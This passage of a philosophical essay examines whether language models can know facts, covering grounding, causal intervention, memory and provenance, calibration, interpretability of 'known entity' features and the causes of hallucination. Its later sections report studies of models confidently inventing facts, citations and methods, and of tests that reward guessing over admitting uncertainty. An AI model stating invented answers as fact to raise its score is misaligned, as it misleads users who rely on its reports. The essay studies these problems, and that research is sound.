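Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare how a person and a model arrive at claims about the world. A person can read and interpret texts, but also has direct experience, which the paper represents as a relation x: H → W from human situations to states of the world. A model processes tokens through its weights to produce an output, which a person then interprets, and nothing in this process corresponds to x. On their view, the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France without learning that it is.

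Their condition for a sound answer is

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims a person would read in the model's answer. The right side is the set of claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. A model hallucinates when it produces a claim outside the right-hand set, even a true one. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that correctly answered a question about Python code, although nothing in the company's customer-service material supported the answer.

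Floridi and colleagues largely agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about the causal facts: a model is connected to Paris through the people who wrote about it. Whether to call this indirect reference or doing without reference is partly a choice of words. But if Floridi and colleagues want the missing relation x to explain why the model does not know what the capital of France is, the same explanation would apply to many people who know the answer but have never been to France. They themselves count reading reliable documents as one way to connect a person's word "Paris" to the city. They can reply that someone who has never been to France still has experience of other cities and has to answer for what they say, but then the model's problem is not its lack of contact with Paris.

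Gomes and Shyam draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on others. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, they hold that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge as well as direct experience can. Much of science works this way. For example, a physicist can reason from results that other people measured decades ago. By their argument, a model can gain knowledge from text, but only if it can have knowledge in the first place.

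### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth show how much can be learned about a sense from other people's words. Colour is the clearest case because only sight gives access to it. Blind people can learn an object's size or shape by touch, so *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls such properties "remappable".

Blind people know a great deal about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as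 stop signs, than about the colours of other manufactured objects. This could be because blind people reason about why things have their colours instead of memorising a list, or because people talk about the colour of stop signs more than the colour of mugs.

Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could correctly name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they did not use this information when sorting the items into groups. In another study, by Marina Bedny's research group, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. People often say that elephants are big, but they seldom have reason to mention how a bear compares with a cow, because those who can see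 both don't need to be told.

Blind and sighted people's knowledge differs most for animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Bedny's group had blind and sighted people judge the similarity of pairs such as a crow and a dove, and the two groups' judgments matched least well for birds. Yet both groups' brains had areas specialised for living things, so vision is evidently not needed for this specialisation to develop. In the preregistered study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people acted out words and listed the features of things. The two groups shared much of their knowledge but differed in fine detail, again most for animals.

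Models trained on text also pick up the structure of colour. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. GPT-3 could then produce suitable codes for other colour names. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, this suggests that its internal arrangement of colour words roughly matched the arrangement of the colours. But the training text may contain colour names next to their codes, which would make the test easier.

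Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a text-only model because they have their other senses. They handle fruit, bump into furniture and hear dogs bark. Their knowledge of colour shows that a person can know facts about something without perceiving it, but not that someone could know those facts without ever having perceived anything.

### Mary and the tomato

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red. Others reply that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but learns no new fact.

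Both sides accept that Mary already knows, before she leaves the room, that ripe tomatoes are red and why they are red. This shared point is more useful than the dispute for the question of what models know, because it means that a person can know facts about colour without being acquainted with colour. Chalmers compares a thinker that has only language to Mary in her room. The comparison slightly overstates what such a thinker has, since Mary has seen shapes, shades of grey and the pages of her books.

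Perception also has the more ordinary use of providing evidence about particular things. Suppose there is a tomato on a table outside Mary's door. She knows more about tomatoes than any greengrocer, but she cannot tell whether this one is ripe until she opens the door. A blind shopper could tell by squeezing it. More training text would not help a text-only model, because nobody has written about this tomato. The model would need somebody to describe the tomato, or a camera to see it.

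### Cameras and robots

Many current models accept both images and text. Chalmers observed that training on images improved results on written tests less than one might expect. A version of GPT-4 trained on both usually scored about the same on exams as a version trained without images. However, such exams mostly cover things people have already put into words, so they are a poor measure of what images add.

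A better test is whether a picture makes the matching word more likely. Researchers measure this with surprisal, −log P(word), which is also the quantity that training reduces. Floridi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a matching scene or caption lowered a word's surprisal by more than the words' tendency to occur together could explain. Certain attention heads in the middle layers carried information about the scene to where the model predicted the word. Surprisal rose when the researchers switched off some of these heads, so the model was using the scene to choose the word. Other researchers found in 2024 that models with vision differed from people in their sensitivity to affordances, the actions an object allows, such as sitting on it or climbing it.

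Floridi and colleagues do not think that images provide grounding. On their view, a digital photograph is a representation that people made with a device, so the model is only matching one representation to another. They make the same objection to robots, which they say process sensor data without experiencing anything. But a human eye also turns light into signals, and the brain receives only those signals. If processing signals rules out contact with the world, it does so for people too. The argument therefore depends on whether these systems have experiences, and so on whether they are conscious. Consciousness may matter for acquaintance with red, but it is much less clear that it matters for finding out whether a tomato is ripe. A working camera's image depends on the colour of the tomato in front of it, so it comes closer to carrying information in Dretske's strict sense than a sentence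 in the training text does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a camera or a body is enough for reference. In their view, a language model that only passes commands to a separate robot gains nothing from the robot's movement. They find newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, which train on images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and the actions it takes. Training preserves some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way.

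Suppose a robot of this kind is packing parts in a factory. Its camera detects where a particular part is lying this morning, which nobody has written down, and the robot uses this information to guide its hand. If the part has moved, the robot can use a new image to redirect its hand. A robot that does this reliably meets the conditions for thin knowledge of where the part is, without relying on other people's descriptions.

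### Predicting a change and causing one

Perception shows an observer what is there, and action may also teach them what would happen if things were different. Goddu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine lights appearing on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red. After a while anyone can predict that green follows red. But they can't tell from the pattern that the lights come from a traffic light outside the window, or that they would vanish without it. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction, however many observations it draws on, could give a system the idea of making something happen, and that people get this idea from experience of goal-directed action.

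There is a mathematical point behind this. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and the needle of a barometer is low on exactly those days. Then

P(rain | needle is low) = 1

Now suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand on days chosen at random. The weather takes no notice, so

P(rain | do(needle is low)) = 0.3

The "do" marks an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside rather than merely observes. A system with data only on needles and rain could predict rain perfectly and still be unable to work out the second number, because its data would look the same if low needles caused the rain.

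Goddu and colleagues are right about data of this kind, but their claim covers every possible set of observations, and some observations are of interventions. If one of the records says that a child pushed the needle down and the day stayed dry, a reader who never touches a barometer can learn from it. A language model's training text contains many records like this, including laboratory reports, recipes that went wrong and arguments about why an engine won't start. Goddu and colleagues themselves trace the human idea of a cause to our experience of our own "and others' goal-directed actions", and watching somebody else act is observation.

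The taxi networks learned only from recorded journeys, so their performance depended heavily on which actions the records contained. The network trained on random walks coped with forced turns that the one trained on shortest routes could not handle, because the random walks included alternative turns. This is knowledge of what difference a turn makes, at least in the sense that it guides the network's choices correctly.

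A being may have to act in order to have the concept of a cause at all. Goddu and colleagues support this with evidence about how children develop. That evidence shows how people acquire the concept, but not whether it could be acquired another way. Knowing about a particular cause does not require intervening on it oneself. For example, people know that the Moon causes the tides without ever having moved it.

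Records of other people's actions help only with questions somebody has already tested. The position of language models has changed in this respect since Goddu and colleagues wrote in 2024. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code, although he also argues that grounding alone does not give a system the means to correct new errors. Running code is an intervention. Suppose a large photograph and an advertisement always appear together on a web page, and the page takes six seconds to load whenever they do. Past loading times cannot show which of them causes the delay. A system that can edit the page can remove the photograph and find that loading still takes six seconds, then put it back, remove the advertisement and find that loading takes one second, which shows that the advertisement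 causes the delay.

Running code also supplies what was missing from Bender and Koller's Java example, in which a model is trained on the text of programs without their outputs. A model that can run a program can give it any input and receive the output. Developers use such results in training too, when they reward a model for code that passes tests, so the model's weights depend partly on what happened when programs ran.

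Software is unusually easy to learn about by experiment, because a model can test a change in seconds and undo it afterwards. Running code cannot reveal whether a new drug damages the liver, so for that a model still depends on people or machines that can carry out the trial. Even when a model discovers something by experiment, such as that an advertisement was slowing a web page down, the discovery is stored in its context window and may be lost when the conversation ends.

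## Remembering where a belief came from, and keeping it up to date

A person who finds out by experiment that an advertisement is slowing down a web page can later remember finding it out. This kind of memory also helps people notice what they have never learned. In *Knowledge and memory*, Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude how to do something with a library for the programming language Ruby. Claude made up three methods in a row. Sloan would have typed the same names if forced to guess, but he didn't guess, because he had no memory of learning them.

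In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory from episodic memory. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and facts. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, including when and where they happened. A programmer who knows that Ruby has a certain method is using semantic memory, and would need episodic memory to recall the afternoon they spent looking it up.

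Suppose a programmer has learned half of the method names that occur to them and is guessing the other half. Suppose also that they have some trace of a memory of learning 80% of the learned names, and a false trace for 10% of the guesses. The probability that a name was learned is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, if it comes with a trace, and 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, if it doesn't. The trace can be vaguer than a memory of a particular event. Sloan admits that he can't connect every method he knows to a time and place, and says only that there is "some tag, some tether".

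### What training leaves out

Ordinary training gives a model the content of a document but, as a rule, no record of where the content came from or when. If each training step t changes the weights by Δₜ, the final weights are

w = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The parts cannot be worked out from this sum, just as 12 could come from adding 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. A model can still learn source details that appear in the text, such as the date at the top of a news article, but it stores them as more content, not as a record of its own training.

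Developers can train a model to cite its sources. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first added each document's title to the end of its text. They then tried adding generated questions and answers that led from titles to facts and from facts to titles. When a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions about scientific papers, the share of its citations that named the right paper rose from 2.4% with the first method to 32.6% with the second. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers, but none of its citations were right. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the researchers restricted its citations to a list of real titles. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own.

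In a test on invented documents, simply showing the model the same texts more often raised its success at naming the title of a complete document from 27% to 75%, but its success at naming the source of its own answers fell from 8% to 6%. With the added questions and answers, it succeeded 95% of the time at naming titles and 54% at naming the sources of its answers. Even so, a correct citation need not identify the document that taught the model the fact. Citing a source correctly is more like knowing which book contains a fact than remembering reading it there. People can also look for sources without relying on the model's own citations. *OLMoTrace* (2025), for example, traces a model's output back to its training text.

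### Facts without memories of learning them

Knowledge does not seem to require episodic memory, the ability to remember particular events. In *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues (1997) described three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering events. One was injured at birth, one by age four and one at age nine. All three had severe amnesia for daily life, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

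Later studies found the same pattern in more patients. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes a group of 18 whose average IQ was 95 but whose average memory score, on a similar scale, was 61. One patient, Jon, arrived at the researchers' laboratory after climbing 171 steps from an underground station because the lift was broken. He usually took the lift and, with no memory of the climb, said confidently that he had taken it that day. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!"

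The case most like a language model's is that of CJ, who developed amnesia after treatment for brain tumours at the age of 11. In *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025) taught him and his younger sister what 12 abbreviations stood for. CJ learned them more slowly, but five years later he recalled nine and his sister three. He could not correctly say where he had learned any of the nine. During the study, he said he had known NCP (National Car Parks) for nine years, from going to the car park. But his sister remembered studying abbreviations she could no longer explain, saying "I know we did these".

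It would be odd to deny that CJ knew what NCP stood for. He may have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere during those five years, but even then he would not have remembered learning them. His false accounts of where he learned them resemble a model's invented citations, because both are plausible and neither comes from a record of what happened.

Researchers still disagree about whether semantic memory depends on the hippocampus. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) argued that people can acquire facts without it. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, argue that normal semantic memory depends on it. In one experiment, H.M., the most studied patient with amnesia, learned none of eight rare words, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335 attempts, compared with about seven for other people. In another study, patients with amnesia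 listed about half as many features of common words as other people. The brain may be better able to compensate for early damage, but even patients with early damage learn slowly in the laboratory.

This dispute is about how people acquire facts and how rich their knowledge becomes. Both sides can accept that a person may know a fact without remembering how they learned it. Brain damage in adulthood can also leave people with facts but no memory of learning them. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who could no longer re-experience any event from his life after a motorcycle accident but kept most of the facts he had learned before it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that people draw on episodic memory in making judgments and that a model's pattern recognition is different, but these patients suggest that knowing a fact does not require episodic memory.

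### Forgotten evidence

Like CJ, most people without amnesia can't remember how they learned much of what they know. They know that Berlin is the capital of Germany but couldn't say who told them. Philosophers ask what justifies a belief once the evidence for it has been forgotten, and they call this the problem of forgotten evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* sets out several replies. Goldman replies that memory is a reliable process. Internalists, who hold that justification depends only on a person's mental life, can appeal to the experience of seeming to remember that something is so. Frise's *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (2016) criticises another common view, that a belief justified at the start stays justified for as long as memory keeps it.

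These replies have different implications for language models. A reliabilist can judge a model by how often training and recall together produce true answers. If justification has to be preserved, the model must have had it at some point, but training adjusts the weights to make a text more likely without first assessing whether the text is true. The internalist reply depends on an experience of seeming to remember, and nobody has shown that models have one. So people may still know things after losing the evidence, but that does not settle whether a model can know things without ever having assessed any evidence.

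Forgetting can also hide a bad source. Dogramaci (2015), in *Forget and Forgive*, imagines Joe, a coffee addict who convinced himself by wishful thinking that coffee is healthy and then forgot how he came to believe it. If his belief is now rational, forgetting made it so, but if it is still irrational, he has no evidence that would give him a reason to change it. Dogramaci argues that it is rational, because people criticise each other's reasoning to make one another more trustworthy as sources, and criticism can no longer improve how Joe reasoned. This argument is less convincing for a model that has picked up a popular falsehood, because criticism can still lead its developers to choose better training text.

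### Four ways to take in something new

A model in use can receive new information in its context window, from a search, from notes that it saved earlier or through further training. These differ in what they leave behind:

| Route | What persists | What it overwrites | If it contradicts the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the context | Nothing after the conversation, unless software saves it | Nothing in the weights | Either answer may win, depending heavily on the wording |
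| Retrieval | The documents, often with a source and date | Nothing in the weights, though people can update the documents | The same, once the search has put a document in the context |
| Saved notes | Text that software can load into later conversations | Older notes, if the software replaces them | The same, once the software has loaded the note |
| Further training | Changed weights | Possibly other stored facts | The new answer may replace the old one, or both may leave traces |

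Sloan compares a model that relies on its context to someone who wakes in a hotel room and finds a scratchpad full of notes they don't remember making. The comparison fits saved notes well, but a note can also contain what CJ lacked. An entry such as "removed the advertisement on 3 May; loading time fell from six seconds to one" records the finding, its date and the evidence for it. The model could use this to repeat the test in a later conversation. But if the note is wrong, the model has no memory of the event to check it against.

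### When the context contradicts the weights

Argentina were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final should accept a report of Spain's victory, but not a sentence saying that the capital of Poland is London. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false sentences like the one about Poland and then asked for the capital. On average, the models answered from their weights about 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often.

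The choice was very sensitive to irrelevant details. Rewording the question shifted the most sensitive model's rate of using its stored answer by at least 80 percentage points. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B accepted the falsehood from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same kind of filler often had the opposite effect.

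Stronger models also accept false statements readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a sentence containing a wrong answer before asking each of 450 questions, many about obscure films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When they gave their own answers before seeing the contradicting sentence, they followed it 85.1% and 84.0% of the time, respectively. The models were more likely to keep their answers about well-known subjects. They may partly have been interpreting the request reasonably, since someone who supplies a sentence and then asks about it may want an answer based on that sentence. In a smaller test, models told to use their own knowledge followed the sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

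Such instructions do not always work. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and ignore a passage. The model gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The questions came from collections where more than one answer was acceptable, so some of these changes may have been sensible, though they still went against the instructions.

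To choose well between a stored fact and a new statement, it helps to know which is more recent and which has the better source. A model's weights usually don't provide the stored fact's date or source, so the model has to rely on cues such as how plausible the new statement sounds. This may work worst for facts that change over time, which most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) recounts experiments in which these were among the facts on which models most resisted contrary text.

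### Adding facts to the weights

Further training can make new information last, but it may damage what the model had already stored. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on all 20, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts if the training had repeated each fact in the same two formats, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples of each.

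Whether the model kept an old fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. In a separate test, the model retained 44–48% after ten later facts taught with varied examples, but only 8–9% after ten taught with repeated statements, however it had learned the original fact. Even forgotten facts left a trace. Training had raised the probability of a sentence stating the fact, and among facts taught by repetition on which the model now failed every question, a typical fact kept 69% of that increase. A wrong answer therefore did not show that the fact was completely lost, as with the Wikipedia facts that models encoded but could not recall.

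Models forget less when the new text overlaps with the old. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on web pages collected after the models' original training had ended. Five improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. Most of the pages came from addresses that earlier collections had covered, so the training probably repeated many old facts.

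Net gains don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong. OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 11.8% of multiple-choice questions about later news and from right to wrong on 6.0%, a net gain of 5.8 points. Some of these changes could come from guessing, so the percentages don't measure exactly how many facts the model gained and lost.

Some of the forgetting seems to occur where the network turns its internal activity into words. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced forgetting mainly to the output vectors of tokens that were rare in the new text. Changing the training procedure prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Repairing the vectors afterwards recovered less than 5%.

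### Withdrawing a belief when its source fails

Suppose a journal retracts a paper because its author invented the data. A doctor who remembers learning from that paper that a drug is safe can stop relying on the claim and reconsider whatever else she learned there. If she has forgotten the source, she may read about the retraction and not realise that it affects anything she believes. A model usually can't tell where the facts in its weights came from, so it has the same problem. A user can paste the retraction into a conversation and get a corrected answer, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next user may get the old answer.

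People who lack episodic memory or can't remember where they learned something still know many facts, so neither lack is enough to show that a model knows nothing. The more serious problem is a model's limited ability to revise what it has stored. Missing provenance makes this worse because nobody can easily find everything in the weights that depends on a discredited source. Reynolds makes a related distinction between corrections people made before a model's training, which it can inherit, and later discoveries, which can affect its answers only if it has a way to get new information while in use. Search and dated notes can provide that information, but the system still needs some way to check it.

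This matters little for the capital of Germany and a great deal for the world champions. A model trained in 2025 had the right answer about the champions until Spain won, when that answer became false even though the model's weights hadn't changed. A sailor at sea without news during the final would have been wrong in the same way. But the sailor could correct the mistake by reading one newspaper on shore, and would normally remember the right answer the next day.

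## Knowing what one does not know

A sailor who missed the 2026 final can say that he doesn't know who won it. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a language model cannot do this. In their seven-stage comparison, people monitor their own uncertainty, look for errors and hold back when they are unsure, and even young children can admit that they don't know something. Language models, they write, "lack metacognition entirely". On this account, a model writes "I'm not sure" because those words are likely text, not because it has detected low confidence, and it has to produce an answer either way.

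Much of this can be tested. If it were right, a model's confidence would be a poor guide to its accuracy, nothing inside the model would distinguish subjects it has information about from those it doesn't, and training could not teach it to withhold answers. The test results also matter for whether a model could have what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, which requires a competent view of one's own competence.

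### Matching confidence to accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence in each answer and 100 with 60%. It is perfectly calibrated if it gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right. If it got only 70 of the first group right and still 60 of the second, it would be overconfident by 20 points on the first group, and its average calibration error across the two groups would be 10 points.

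A calibrated model's confidence may not help identify its mistakes. If a model were 75% confident on all 200 questions and got 150 right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The result is 70% for the model with two levels of confidence and 50%, the same as chance, for the model that is always 75% confident.

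Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested how well Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights could tell whether their answers were right. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. The match was much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. The researchers also asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. Without worked examples, the probabilities the models gave were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With examples, the answers that a model rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers overall.

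In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, and if 20 were right, they trained the model to estimate two thirds. After training on trivia, the largest model gave well-calibrated estimates for new trivia questions, and 86% of the time it rated a question it could answer above one it couldn't. The figure was 93% for arithmetic but only 61% for completing stories, and on unfamiliar tasks the estimates were often badly calibrated, mostly too low. The estimates did change sensibly with new information. The model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and 78% when the context included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame.

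Such estimates might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different training data, using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's average estimate for itself | 46% | 41% |
| B's average estimate for itself | 41% | 48% |

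Each model was about six points more confident on the questions it could answer. The estimates contained only a little information about the particular model. These results are from 2022, and most of the models had not received the further training that current products receive. In a quick test, a model trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but making all its probabilities less extreme by the same adjustment largely fixed the problem. This suggests that preference training had distorted the scale of the model's confidence more than it had destroyed the information.

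Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from 2023 models. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people in 32 slightly different wordings. GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers agreed. Jacomy and Borra call a model's ignorance an "unknown unknown", since the model always "assumes" that it knows. But their prompts did not invite the models to decline, so the experiment could not show whether a model could report uncertainty. It does show that inconsistency is a useful warning sign. Software could ask a model the same question several times and flag the answer as unreliable if it kept changing, although GPT-4's completely consistent answers were still wrong about one time in ten.

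### Recognising a name

Calibration describes a model's outputs, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that the model has any internal monitor. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked for one in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search for features that were active for only one of the two groups.

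The researchers found some features that responded to known names and others that responded to unknown names, and the same features did so for all four types of name. One feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, to "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

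These features affected whether the model answered. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network, which interrupts the mechanism that normally retrieves facts about it.

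The researchers found the features in the version of the model trained only to predict text. Later training taught the chat version to decline some questions, apparently by using a distinction already present in the model. Learning that distinction makes sense for prediction, because text about a famous player continues differently from text about an unknown one.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name, and changed the same features while it answered. Strengthening the "unknown" features moved the answer towards "no", and strengthening the "known" features moved it towards "yes". The effects were small, and without any change the model leaned towards "yes" even for names it could recall nothing about. Its reports were therefore poor, but they depended to some extent on an internal state that tracked what it could recall.

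In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and when the researchers asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. If the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress this default. This happened with Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

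The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, although the model apparently had no suitable paper to offer. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer about Karpathy too.

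The model used its recognition of the name as a sign that it had the answer. People make the same mistake when a subject feels so familiar that they start answering a question they can't answer. But they usually notice partway through, whereas the model completed its sentence with a plausible title.

Both studies used strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added changes about twice as large as the model's normal activity. The Anthropic team found that activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so these features are evidently only part of what decides whether a model answers. They may also reflect fame more than self-knowledge, since other models are likely to recognise the same names. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether Claude has any deeper awareness of its own knowledge or just makes a plausible guess about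 what it probably knows.

Ferrando and colleagues also report a result that extends a little beyond names. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the strength of one feature just before the answer began helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one about 73% of the time. The same feature was active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so the model may use one representation both for information that nobody has disclosed and for information it cannot recall. The feature is only a crude monitor of uncertainty, but it refutes the claim that models have no such monitor.

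### Why models guess

Language models often state plausible falsehoods as fact, an error usually called "hallucination". This is puzzling if models have some signal of their own ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation for errors that arise when a model learns to predict text and another for errors that survive later training.

The first explanation holds even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that produces statements can also judge them, by accepting a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold. They prove that

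error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model produces a false statement. The misjudgment rate is how often it misjudges whether a statement is true, when half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are true and false, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Training on text also tends to keep δ small, since if a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions. So a model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones must produce many false ones.

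Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only if it has come across it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many the model has missed. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species that are new to her.

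A model can give a wrong answer without being overconfident. If it had never come across a person's birthday, a calibrated model would give every date a probability of about 1/365. The model has no idea which date is right, but the program still picks one and prints it, and 364 times out of 365 it is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, none in the right season. A reader who saw only one answer would have seen no sign of the model's uncertainty.

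Quattrociocchi and colleagues call hallucination "structurally unavoidable". Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for models that have so far been trained just to predict text. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Later training could make a language model behave more like this program, and their second explanation is about why it often hasn't.

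Most tests of language models reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for guessing on such a test is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If the test instead takes away a point for each wrong answer, the expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

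Declining to answer scores 0 under both rules:

| Chance of being right | Guessing, errors score 0 | Guessing, errors score −1 | Declining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.995 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the first rule, guessing always raises a model's expected score, even on a question about a stranger's birthday. Under the second, it does so only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose a general version in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold set by the test. Guessing then raises the expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, that chance must be above 90%. They want tests to state the threshold in the instructions so that a model can decide when to answer.

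The arithmetic shows that these tests reward guessing, but it does not show how much of models' guessing the tests cause. Developers choose what to reward in their own training, and they can penalise errors there even if the public tests do not. If scoring is an important cause of guessing, though, models should differ widely in how often they guess, depending on how their developers trained them.

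### How often current models guess

They do differ widely. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience that follows the second rule, with a point for a right answer, a point off for a wrong one and nothing for declining. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also gives a hallucination rate:

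hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

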